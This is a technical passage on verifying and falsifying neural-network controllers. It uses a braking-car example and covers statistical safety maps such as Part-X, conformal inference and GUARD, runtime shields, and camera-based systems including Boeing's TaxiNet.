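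Another way to reduce the number of cells is to use small ones only where they help. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) illustrates this with a system that can fall into a pit. Its splitting method puts small cells near the pit and near the network's decision boundaries, where a slight change of state changes the chosen action. The resulting map gives each cell an upper bound on the probability of a fall. The bounds were similar to those from a simpler partition that needed far more cells.

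A tool can also split the proof for a cell into cases without dividing the starting states. The CLIPPER algorithm in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) can divide the range of a state at a later control step, or treat positive and negative inputs to a neuron separately. It has proved the cell safe once it has proved every case.

The earlier variant of the braking controller shows why this helps. It brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 5 when the car starts above 18 m/s. A verifier that treats the cell [40, 50] × [15, 20] as one case must assume the weaker braking at the highest speed, which gives a margin of 40 − 44 = −4 metres. If it separates the two commands, the slower cars need at most 0.11 × 18² = 35.6 metres to stop, and the faster ones, which brake twice as hard, need at most 22. Both cases are safe, so the verifier proves the cell safe without adding cells to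 the map.

### Using the map while the system runs

An incomplete map can still be useful in operation. Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that looks up the state at the start of each encounter. If the state lies in a cell proved safe, the network steers. Otherwise, the monitor switches to a more robust controller, which they do not specify.

One lookup per encounter is enough as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes, because a run from a proved cell is then safe until the encounter ends. If the other aircraft turns after five seconds, for example, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor can't look up the new state because the map covers only states on the 8,000-foot circle. For the same reason, the monitor shouldn't return control to the network halfway through an encounter.

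Measurement error also affects the lookup, so the monitor should trust the network only if every cell that could contain the true state is proved. Suppose the braking car's sensor reads 46 metres and 19 metres per second, and the distance may be off by 2 metres. The reading lies in the proved cell [45, 50] × [17.5, 20], but the true distance could be 44 metres, which would put the car in the unknown cell next to it.

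The backup controller must also be safe when it starts from the states it receives. A backup that brakes at 8 m/s² easily stops in time from the unknown cell, since it needs only 25 metres to stop from the highest speed, but it would hit the wall from (20, 20). Only a backup that brakes at 10 m/s² or more can stop in time from every start in the rectangle.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that consults a map at every step. A shield is a program that checks each action a network proposes and replaces it if it breaks a safety rule. Checking every action made each episode 31 to 40 times slower to compute in Particle World, a test environment in which an agent moves around obstacles.

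To find out where the shield is unnecessary, they divided the network's possible inputs into regions in a falsification-first order:

1. Sample each region. If no sample violates the rules, mark the region as probably safe. Otherwise, split it or mark it as unsafe.
2. Give the probably safe regions to Marabou, a sound verifier for neural networks. If it finds a violation, mark the region as unsafe.
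3. Merge neighbouring unsafe regions into larger ones.
4. During operation, switch the shield on only when the input lies in an unsafe region.

Sampling took 4 to 8 minutes for each network, and the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. The "unsafe" regions are falsified in the sense used above, since each contains at least one bad input but may contain many good ones. The proofs are easier than those for the braking car or ACAS Xu because they concern a single decision by the network, not a whole run. Marabou is both sound and complete for such questions, so it always reaches an answer given enough time.

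Merging was necessary because Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and finding the right one at every step took too long. The merged regions also contain some inputs that Marabou had proved safe, so the shield switches on more often than it has to. This takes extra time but doesn't reduce safety.

For the five networks tested in Particle World, the shield was active for between 29% and 45% of the steps, and episodes were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. That is a clear improvement, but still a serious slowdown for a robot that has to react quickly. In a second environment, where a simulated robot navigates without a map, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time, so those results rely on sampling alone.

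### Coverage and the chance of a crash

A coverage of 72.9% means that 72.9% of the rectangle's volume is proved safe. This percentage would equal the braking car's chance of stopping safely only if every start in the rectangle were equally likely and every unproved start led to a crash.

The second condition fails because the unproved cells contain many safe starts. If all starts were equally likely, the chance of a safe stop would be about 91%. The first condition usually fails too. If drivers in traffic notice the wall late, half of all runs might begin in [20, 30] × [15, 20], where most starts lead to a crash. If they always notice it from at least 50 metres away, every run begins in a proved cell.

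Coverage also depends on the size of the initial set and the variables used to describe it, even when the controller stays the same. Extending the initial set to 100 metres adds 12 cells, all easy to prove, and raises coverage from 72.9% to 86.5%. Describing the starts by the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, gives more weight to fast starts, and the same proved cells then make up only 65% of the initial set.

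A map can still support a statement about probability if we know how often each initial state occurs. The probabilities of the cells proved safe then add up to a lower bound on the chance that a run of the model is safe. Clavière and colleagues note that aviation typically requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. The ACAS Xu map's coverage of 90.3% can't be compared with that limit, because it doesn't account for how often aircraft meet at each angle or how many of the red states lead to a collision.

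Robot experiments show that the certified share of a controller's input space can differ greatly from the share of its actual inputs that fall in certified regions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a controller in which a large network interprets images and instructions and a small one chooses the action. A tool certifies regions of the small network's inputs, and a shield checks the actions everywhere else. The certificates are statistical and cover only single actions, so they are weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu, but comparing the certified regions with the inputs met in use is still informative.

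| Simulated task | Certified volume | Share of actions the shield replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom network | 78.9% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 0.74% |

The indoor robot with the custom network had the smallest certified volume, but the shield replaced only about one action in 800. With the off-the-shelf model, the certified volume was larger and the shield replaced nine times as many actions. The difference depends on how often the robot enters uncertified regions and how often the network proposes an unsafe action there.

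Corsi, Kim and Fox also prove that the share of steps a robot spends in uncertified regions is at most the uncertified volume multiplied by the peak density of visits. This density is how many times more often the robot visits its most common states than it would if it visited all states equally. If the density is 10 and 1% of the volume is uncertified, the robot spends at most 10% of its steps there. With 10% uncertified, the limit rises to 100% and so guarantees nothing. On a physical robot, 22.9% of the volume was uncertified, and the shield activated in 7.8% of the steps.

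## Maps built from samples and statistics

Many simulators don't give access to the equations that a sound verifier needs, so several methods build a map from simulated runs alone. They fit a statistical model to the robustness values, predict the value at starting states that haven't been simulated, and label each region accordingly. The map marks regions as safe, unsafe or undecided, as a verifier's map does, but its "safe" labels are predictions rather than proofs.

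### How Part-X labels a box

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a falsifier that also estimates where undiscovered failures may lie and how much of the search space they fill.

Part-X uses Gaussian processes, the usual model behind Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process treats robustness as an unknown smooth function that has similar values at nearby starts. After a few runs, it gives a predicted robustness Ŷ(x) for every start x and a standard deviation s(x), which is zero at the simulated starts and grows with distance from them. Part-X fits a separate process in each box, so a jump in robustness in one part of the space doesn't distort the fit elsewhere.

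Each round goes as follows:

1. In every undecided box, simulate enough spread-out starts to fit a Gaussian process.
2. Add more runs one at a time, each at the start with the largest expected improvement, and refit after each. The expected improvement is the average amount by which the model expects a new run to beat the lowest value found so far.
3. Estimate a lower bound L on the box's minimum and an upper bound U on its maximum.
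4. Label the box "satisfying" if L > 0, "violating" if U < 0 and "remaining" otherwise.
5. Share some extra runs among the boxes that already have a label, with more for those where the model puts more probability below zero. If the new fit no longer supports a label, reopen the box.
6. Cut the remaining and reopened boxes in half along a random direction, and start the next round.

At the 5% level used in the experiments, the bounds are

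L = minimum over the box of Ŷ(x) − 1.96 s(x),
U = maximum over the box of Ŷ(x) + 1.96 s(x).

The search ends when the simulations run out, or when every box either has a label or is too small to cut. In a worked example from *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022), the first satisfying boxes appear in the third round, and a region that had a label in the seventh round reopens in the eighth.

Part-X only estimates L and U. It evaluates the fitted surface at, for example, 100 random points and takes the lowest value. It repeats this ten times and averages the results, with a small allowance for their spread. The lowest value at 100 random points can't be below the surface's true minimum and is usually above it, so the error makes the label "satisfying" more likely.

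In the braking car example, the corner (39, 20) of the box [39, 49] × [15, 20] crashes by 1 metre. Even if the fitted surface were exact, the lowest of 100 random points would be about 1.8 metres above the minimum on average. Part-X would then typically label the box satisfying, although 0.25% of its starts crash. With 500 points the gap falls to 0.8 metres, and the box would usually stay undecided. The expected-improvement step would probably have simulated a crash near that corner, but the labelling rule uses only the random points. An engineer should therefore check the list of failing runs before accepting any label.

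Part-X can also build a map from the runs of another falsifier's failed search, without simulating anything itself. It splits and labels boxes until too few runs are left in each.

### Estimating how much fails

The falsification volume is the share of the search space that leads to failed runs. For the braking car, the true value is about 9%. Part-X estimates it in two ways. One adds up the volumes of the violating and remaining boxes, and the other adds up the volume where the Gaussian processes predict a value below zero.

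Pedrielli and colleagues tried both on three standard two-variable test functions, counting negative values as failures. They ran each search 50 times, with 5,000 evaluations per run. The table converts their volumes into shares of the search space.

| Function | Violating and remaining boxes | Gaussian-process estimate | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 47.5% | 40.70% | 40.65% |
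| Goldstein–Price | 29.4% | 7.60% | 7.55% |
| Himmelblau | 32.0% | 17.67% | 17.03% |

The Gaussian-process estimates are close to those from random sampling, while the box totals are much too high because many boxes still had no label when the evaluations ran out. In Khandait's rerun, the box total for Rosenbrock rose to 72%, but the Gaussian-process estimate stayed at 40.7%.

The two Himmelblau estimates differ by 0.6 percentage points. Random sampling with the stated 150,000 evaluations would have an error of only about 0.1 points, and the 50 repetitions of Part-X gave almost identical results. One of the two estimates is probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the repetitions, because they could all share the same error.

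The second experiment used the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, a conventional autopilot that Part-X treats as a black box. The starting roll, pitch and yaw could vary, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. Pedrielli and colleagues again ran 50 searches of 5,000 simulations for each starting altitude.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Estimated failing share | Lowest altitude Part-X found (feet) |
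|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 0.038% | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.026% | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.024% | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.00003% | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

Part-X is clearly better than random sampling at finding rare crashes, but its estimates of very small failure volumes are less convincing. The aircraft's lowest altitude rises by almost exactly one foot for every foot of starting altitude, which puts the highest start that leads to a crash at about 2,338.4 feet. From 2,338.5 feet, the aircraft probably clears the ground every time, at its closest by an inch or less, yet the estimated failing share hardly changes. At 2,338 feet, the 95% confidence interval for the volume includes zero, even though 35 searches found a crash.

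Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues (2023), in the journal version of *Part-X*, present the method as a way for engineers to decide whether they have run enough tests. Engineers can keep adding runs until the probability of an undiscovered failure looks low enough. But the 2021 paper equates the falsification volume with the probability that a failing input exists, which is a different quantity. For the braking car, the falsification volume is only 9%, although a failing start certainly exists.

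### What the error theorem guarantees

Pedrielli and colleagues also prove a bound on the volume that Part-X wrongly labels satisfying. They assume that the search space is closed and bounded, and that the robustness function is bounded and is smooth within each of a collection of regions. They also assume that the first fit passes cross-validation, a test of how well the model predicts runs left out of the fit, and that the settings of the Gaussian processes are known. In practice, Part-X estimates these settings from the runs used for the fit, so the last assumption does not strictly hold.

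Under these assumptions, the wrongly labelled volume stays within a chosen tolerance with at least a certain probability. That probability is a product with a factor 1 − δ for each box that Part-X labels or reopens, and the factors for satisfying boxes count twice. For a box with n runs,

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where p is the model's probability of a failure in the box and α is a significance level, which halves with every cut.

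With as few runs as the experiments used, this guarantee is almost useless. With 20 runs in a box and α = 0.05, the factor is at most about 0.5, even when p = 1. With ten satisfying boxes, the guaranteed probability falls to about one in a million. A factor of 0.99 would take about 1,900 runs in a single box, and each search had only 5,000 runs in total. With so few runs, the evidence for Part-X has to come from the experimental results.

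### Conformal regression

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use a method that still works when the fitted model is poor. They simulate random starts from a region, fit a model to half of the runs and measure its errors on the other half. With n held-out runs and a permitted error rate of ε, they take the k-th smallest error as a margin d, where

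k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The value of a new random run then lies within d of its prediction with probability at least 1 − ε. A bad model has larger errors, so its margin d is wider, but the guarantee still holds. The proof assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the others, but nothing about the simulator.

With 100 runs and ε = 5%, the margin is the 49th smallest of 50 errors. If the margin is 1.5 metres and the predictions across a box range from 2 to 12 metres, the interval for the whole box is 0.5 to 13.5 metres. This interval lies above zero, so the box counts as safe. If the interval lies below zero, the box counts as unsafe, and if it contains zero, the algorithm splits the box and samples the pieces. In the experiments, Fan and colleagues labelled a piece too small to split as unsafe if they found a counterexample in it, and as unknown otherwise.

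One of their systems is a lane-keeping controller trained by reinforcement learning. They labelled the whole initial set safe for a requirement that limits the car's angle. For a requirement that the car settle near the centre of the lane within two seconds, they labelled 77.2% of the set safe, 22.0% unsafe and 0.8% unknown.

"Safe" here allows up to 5% of runs to fail. That rate is an average over the region, so the failures may all come from one corner. The guarantee also covers the whole procedure, including the sampling that determines the label. Before the region is sampled, the chance that it will be called safe and the next run from it will fail is at most 5%. If repeated sampling would label the region safe only one time in ten, half of the runs after a "safe" label could fail and the guarantee would still hold.

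For a 95% guarantee, the method also needs at least 19 runs per region held out for measuring errors. On a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with diabetes, Fan and colleagues used 10 runs per region and held out 5. The rule then requires the sixth smallest error, but there are only five. For a patient who eats five meals a day, they labelled the entire space safe, but 6.6% of it was unsafe according to their own reference data.

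The 5% applies to the distribution the engineer supplied, so it may not hold if the system meets different conditions in use. The 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* lists later methods designed to tolerate such a shift.

### GUARD

Boxes become expensive as the number of variables grows. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, do without them in GUARD, a method for testing automated driving in simulation. They fit one Gaussian process to the whole space of a traffic scenario, such as a car cutting in, and calculate at each point the probability that the vehicle keeps a required distance:

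probability of a pass = Φ((μ − γ)/σ),

where μ and σ are the model's prediction and standard deviation, γ is the required distance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A point belongs to the pass region if this probability is at least α, to the fail region if the probability of a failure is at least α, and otherwise to the uncertain region. For the braking car, γ is 0. A predicted gap of 0.6 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a pass probability of 73%, which is a pass at α = 0.7 but uncertain at α = 0.95.

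GUARD chooses its first 200 tests where the model is most uncertain. After that, it picks the point with the largest value of 0.5σ − |μ − γ|, which favours uncertain points near the boundary between passing and failing. Part-X's expected improvement criterion favours the worst failures, but for a map, locating the boundary is more important than finding how severe each failure is.

Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios with five variables each, using 1,000 tests per scenario and α = 0.7. GUARD assigned 94.3% of the space to the pass or fail region. They call this share coverage, but none of it is proved. Of the points GUARD labelled as passes, 5.9% were failures, and it put 58.9% of all failures in the fail region. Their version of the conformal method did much worse. Of the points it labelled as passes, 23.8% were failures, and it found 16.6% of all failures. The 1,000-test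 limit may have hurt it, since that is enough for only ten regions at the 100 runs per region that Fan and colleagues mostly used.

The reference data also favour GUARD somewhat. Tu and colleagues simulated each scenario on a fine grid and interpolated between its points, so no failure narrower than the grid spacing could appear. They acknowledge that the method assumes a smooth safety measure. The map is still useful in development. When they made the planner more aggressive, the predicted fail region grew from 18.5% to 24.0% of the space, and the comparison showed which situations the new version handled worse.

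### A fitted surface and an enclosure

Suppose training left the braking network with a narrow defect, so that it doesn't brake at speeds between 12 and 12.05 metres per second. In the cell [30, 40] × [10, 15], this affects 1% of the starts. The car crashes from all of them, because it covers at least 48 metres in 4 seconds.

Thirty random runs would miss the defect about 74% of the time. In those cases, a Gaussian process would fit a smooth surface through 30 good values, report a small standard deviation, and label the cell "satisfying". Part-X's assumption of smoothness within regions permits such a defect, but the algorithm cannot determine where the regions begin and end. The conformal label "safe" would be correct by its own definition, because 99% of runs from the cell are safe.

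A sound verifier must enclose every command the network can produce at speeds from 10 to 15 metres per second. The enclosure includes the command not to brake, so the verifier can't return "safe" for the cell, whether or not anyone has simulated that command. Splitting the cell would confine the unresolved region to a thin strip around 12 metres per second.

Another sample-based method, from *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025), assumes that inputs with the same behaviour form convex regions, so it skips any new input that lies between inputs already known to behave alike. The variant of the braking controller that brakes at 10 m/s² above 18 m/s breaks this assumption. From 20 metres away, the car stops in time at 14 m/s and at 19 m/s, but at 16.5 m/s it needs 27 metres and crashes.

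A statistical label can also be correct where the verifier cannot produce a proof. In the braking example, the verifier can never prove the box [42, 44] × [19, 20] as a whole. A Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres would put the smallest gap there at no less than about 1 metre and correctly label the box satisfying. That label gives the engineer a reason to try a tighter verifier, but the box stays unknown until one succeeds.

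For a map that keeps proofs separate, the statistical labels translate as follows.

| Statistical label | Status in the map | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying, safe or pass | Unknown | Run the verifier |
| Violating, unsafe or fail, with a validated failing run | Falsified | Try to prove the cell wholly unsafe |
| Violating, unsafe or fail, without one | Unknown | Simulate the start with the lowest prediction |
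| Remaining or uncertain | Unknown, or falsified if a validated run fails | Split, then search or verify the pieces |

In every row, a validated failing run overrides the statistical label.

Merging the labels would do more harm than the error rate of a single box suggests, because the chance of at least one error grows with each statistically checked box. If 40 satisfying boxes each had an independent 5% chance of containing a failure, the chance that all 40 were safe would be 13%. Proved cells are all safe, however many there are. A monitor that lets the network steer from every cell labelled "safe" would also let it steer from 12.02 metres per second.

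### Letting the statistics set the order

Even with the labels kept apart, the verifier can use the statistical map to choose which cells to try first, where to cut them and which attempts to skip. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for controllers that steer by camera in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They replace the camera with a learned image generator, so their proofs apply only to the loop with that generator.

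The algorithm first simulates 1,000 runs and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values. To set each cell's priority, it divides the smallest predicted distance from zero in the cell by the width of the verifier's bounds for the larger cell it came from, caps this ratio at 1, and multiplies it by the cell's volume. It processes big cells with a wide margin first. If the sign of the robustness value is uncertain under the model anywhere in a cell, the algorithm splits the cell without calling the verifier.

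Suppose the verifier has failed on the region [40, 60] × [15, 20] of the braking map, with bounds on the gap from −4 to about 40 metres. In the half with the longer distances, the smallest predicted gap is 10 metres, so the ratio is 10/44, or 0.23. The verifier takes this half first and proves it. In the other half, the predicted gap falls to zero at (40, 20), so the algorithm splits that half at once, skipping a proof attempt that would have failed.

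Every verdict still comes from a sound enclosure, so a badly fitted Gaussian process can't produce a false proof, though it can waste time or leave a provable cell unknown.

Geng and colleagues compared several ways of splitting, allowing 400 seconds for the two systems with two variables and 800 seconds for those with four. The table shows the percentage of the initial set left unknown at the end. The rest was proved safe or wholly unsafe, or the equivalent where the requirement was to reach a goal.

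| Method | Mountain car (2 variables) | Pendulum (2) | Cart and pole (4) | Braking car (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statistical model, split every variable | 0.9 | 22.7 | 27.5 | 87.2 |
| Statistical order, split every variable | 1.0 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 80.6 |
| Statistical order, split where predicted robustness varies most | 1.0 | 4.3 | 63.4 | 61.0 |
| Statistical order, split by cause | 1.0 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 55.6 |

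Order alone brings a modest gain. On the mountain car, it cut the number of verifier calls from 3,837 to 2,998 and the time to settle 90% of the set from 76 to 63 seconds. The choice of where to split matters far more, but the fitted surface can lead to poor splits. On the cart and pole, splitting where the predicted robustness varies most left more than twice as much unknown as using no model. This rule rarely split the cart's speed, because speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up. But speed also changes later camera frames, and that was loosening the enclosure.

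The rule in the last row treats the two causes of an "unknown" differently. If the predicted robustness changes sign within a cell, the cell probably contains both good and bad starts, so the algorithm cuts across the predicted boundary. Otherwise the enclosure is probably too loose, so the algorithm simulates one run from the centre of each possible half and cuts along the variable that most changes the controller's commands. On the cart and pole, only this method settled 90% of the initial set in time, after 556 seconds.

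## Controllers that see through cameras

Geng and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator because no equation turns a physical state into a picture. A falsifier doesn't need such an equation, because a simulator renders the picture at every step. A sound verifier must compute a set containing every command the controller can give from a cell of states, so it first needs a description guaranteed to cover every picture the camera could take from that cell. The same distance to the car ahead can produce many pictures, depending on the light, the weather and the colour of the car.

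The verifier needs the set of pictures that a real road can produce, and nobody knows how to write that set down. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every picture of a car 5 metres ahead, which is hard to state precisely in mathematics. Allowing every possible combination of pixels doesn't help, because the network could then return almost any command.

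### Finding out where the pictures matter

Compositional falsification avoids using images for as long as possible. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applies it to systems with an image classifier, a network that decides, for example, whether a picture shows an obstacle. The method replaces the real classifier first with one that is always right and detects every obstacle, then with one that is always wrong and misses them all. Neither replacement needs pictures, so the falsifier only has to vary quantities such as speed and distance.

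Suppose the braking car has a camera and a classifier that processes its images. If the classifier recognises the wall at the start, the car brakes at 5 m/s² as before. If not, the car keeps its speed until a short-range radar detects the wall at 20 metres, then brakes at the same rate. The horizon is now long enough for every car to stop. If the classifier is always right, the final gap is still d − v²/10. If it is always wrong, the gap is 20 − v²/10, whatever the starting distance. The two formulas divide the rectangle of starting states into three regions.

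| Outcome | Starting states | Share of the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with either classifier | v up to 14.1 m/s | 61% |
| Crash with either classifier | v²/10 greater than d | 9% |
| Depends on the classifier | all others | 30% |

From (40, 15), for example, the car stops 17.5 metres before the wall if the classifier recognises it, and crashes if it doesn't.

Dreossi and colleagues use the term "region of uncertainty" for the starting conditions whose outcome depends on the classifier. They generate pictures only for this region and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong. They then simulate the complete system with those pictures, because a misclassified picture doesn't always lead to a crash.

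### The emergency braking study

The test case was a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake approaching a stationary car. The initial speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour and the initial distance from 0 to 60 metres. The requirement was that the cars never collide. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on the classifier to detect a car ahead, so the region of uncertainty includes only runs that start more than 30 metres away.

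Dreossi and colleagues tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They generated pictures of a car on a desert highway, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. For each network, they recorded whether it detected the car in 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three variables, then interpolated between the results to make a rough map of the network's mistakes. On 300 new pictures, the map was wrong 8.7% of the time for AlexNet and 17.3% of the time for Inception-v3.

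Inception-v3 recognised more of the pictures. AlexNet did better when the car was in one of the two lanes than when it was in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training set had too few pictures of cars there. Dreossi and colleagues therefore searched the region of uncertainty with dark pictures of a car near the middle of the road. They report these runs with AlexNet:

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Robustness value | Result |
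|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | safe |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | safe |

In the three safe runs, the classifier misreads the picture but the car still stops in time. To check that the classifier had caused the collisions, Dreossi and colleagues repeated two of them at the same speed and distance, but with the other car at the side of the road, where AlexNet detects it. The robustness value rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one run and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other.

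Inception-v3 misclassified a single picture but classified the ones around it correctly. The mistake had no effect on braking, although it had looked like a promising lead, because the car in that picture was 4.88 metres away and the system relies on radar at that distance.

In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation pictures correctly, but when they sampled the cow's position, its rotation and the strength of the red colour channel, they found a cluster of misclassified pictures. Most of these errors led to a collision with the cow.

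### What the three-way map proves

Dreossi and colleagues drew the boundaries of the three regions in the emergency braking study with Breach, which samples runs, so none of the regions is proved. "Safe with either classifier" means that sampling found no failure there. The collisions are stronger evidence because they are runs of the complete model with the real classifier, but they still need the usual check for numerical error.

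A sound verifier could prove part of such a map safe without any model of the camera. In the braking example, the verifier overestimates the stopping distance as 0.11v², which is less than 20 metres for speeds up to 13.4 metres per second. So it can prove 56% of the rectangle safe whatever the classifier does. Dreossi and colleagues suggest extending their method to proof this way, but the region of uncertainty would still need a separate argument.

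The two artificial classifiers cover every case here only because the braking car classifies one picture. A real system classifies many pictures per run and may get some right and others wrong. For an emergency brake, missing every obstacle is normally the worst case, since each detection can only add braking, but in other systems a mix of right and wrong answers can be worse. At a fork in the road, for example, a car may pass safely on the left if the classifier is always right and on the right if it is always wrong, but hit the divider if the answer changes halfway. A sound verifier therefore has to allow any classifier answer at every step.

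### Boeing's taxiing network

TaxiNet, an experimental system developed by Boeing, steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures with the flight simulator X-Plane and VerifAI, the falsifier that varies scene descriptions. Boeing did not at first tell the researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the network might be weak.

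Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many test runs started further away, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker version:

eventually[0,10] always (distance from the centreline ≤ 1.5).

The plane must come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. The search varied six parameters:

- the starting position across the runway, up to 8 metres from the centreline;
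- the starting position along the runway, up to 2,000 metres;
- the starting angle, up to 30 degrees either way;
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm;
- the type of cloud, out of six;
- the amount of rain.

The plane met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. Finding the causes was harder than finding the failures. Plotting the robustness values against each parameter showed that the network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and that the plane veered off around 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

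In a third pattern, which was harder to explain, the plane often failed in the early afternoon under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and the network did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

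They also reran the failures they had found, this time giving the steering controller the plane's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates, the equivalent of an always-right classifier. The plane then met the requirement every time, so the controller had not caused the failures.

For the repair, they trained new networks on pictures generated by VerifAI, keeping the size of the training set the same.

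| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton sequence) | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Random scenes were enough to remove the dependence on the time of day and the clouds. The evenly spread scenes hardly changed the overall success rate, but they greatly reduced the number of planes that left the runway. If each network had about 4,000 test runs, that number fell from roughly 156 to 24, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

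The crossing was harder to fix. With a network retrained on extra pictures of it, the plane rarely left the runway there but still strayed several metres from the centreline, and the network did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions. Adding pictures of the crossing to an already retrained network reduced its success rate from 82% to 73%. The best version still failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment.

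### Replacing the camera with a generator

These success rates come from random runs in a simulator. Proving anything about taxiing by camera requires a much simpler source of images than X-Plane. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses a small neural network that generates a runway image from the plane's position and angle. The controller is also simpler than Boeing's and takes grayscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

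The generator has two more inputs, called latent variables, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same state. For example, the plane may be next to a dash of the centreline or between two dashes. The researchers trained the generator together with a second network, which was trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from simulated ones. This set-up is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original.

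Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs: position, angle and the two latent variables. A verifier can enclose its output like that of any other small network. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Divide the plane's positions and angles into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering command over all its states and all permitted values of the latent variables.
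3. Use these bounds to list every cell the plane might enter next.
4. Mark the cells off the runway and every cell that might lead to them, as in the map for the LiDAR robot.

A plane that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells include every starting position on the runway, provided the plane points roughly along it. The researchers also proved that a plane starting at most 10 degrees off course reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

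All of this assumes that the generator can produce every picture the camera will take. To check how closely this holds, the researchers computed the distance from each of the 10,000 training pictures to the closest picture the generator can make. Most of the distances were small, but a network can react to small differences, so this doesn't extend the proof to the real camera. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed pictures near the limits, and the proof covers only the narrower range.

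The training pictures show a single 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover the conditions in which Boeing's network failed, such as dim morning light, the moving shadow and the runway crossing.

### Faster controllers are harder to prove

The taxiing controller in that proof updates its command only once a second. A faster controller usually steers better, but it makes the proof harder because the method rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells at every update. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured this effect on the same taxiing system and developed a method for a controller that reacts continuously.

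| Control updates per second | Cells reported safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, with wider error margins | 83% |

For each cell, they replaced the combined generator and controller with a local linear model, a formula of the form

output = a × position + b × angle + c, plus or minus an error margin.

They fitted the formula to simulated states in and around the cell and set the margin from the largest differences between the formula and the network. CORA then computed where the plane could go under any output within that margin of the formula.

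The result is a proof only if the network's output stays within the margin everywhere, including between the simulated states. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm this with two neural-network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80% of the cells, neither verifier reached an answer, even when the time limit for α,β-CROWN was raised to 12 hours. Most of the other cells passed, but in a few the network's output went about 5% beyond the margin. The team therefore widened all the margins by 10%, which gives the 83% in the last row.

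That figure depends mainly on sampling, even though a sound tool was used for the plane's motion. In a map that separates proofs from sampled results, most of those cells would be unknown. An incorrect margin in one cell can also invalidate the verdicts for others, because a cell is safe only if all the cells it leads to are safe.

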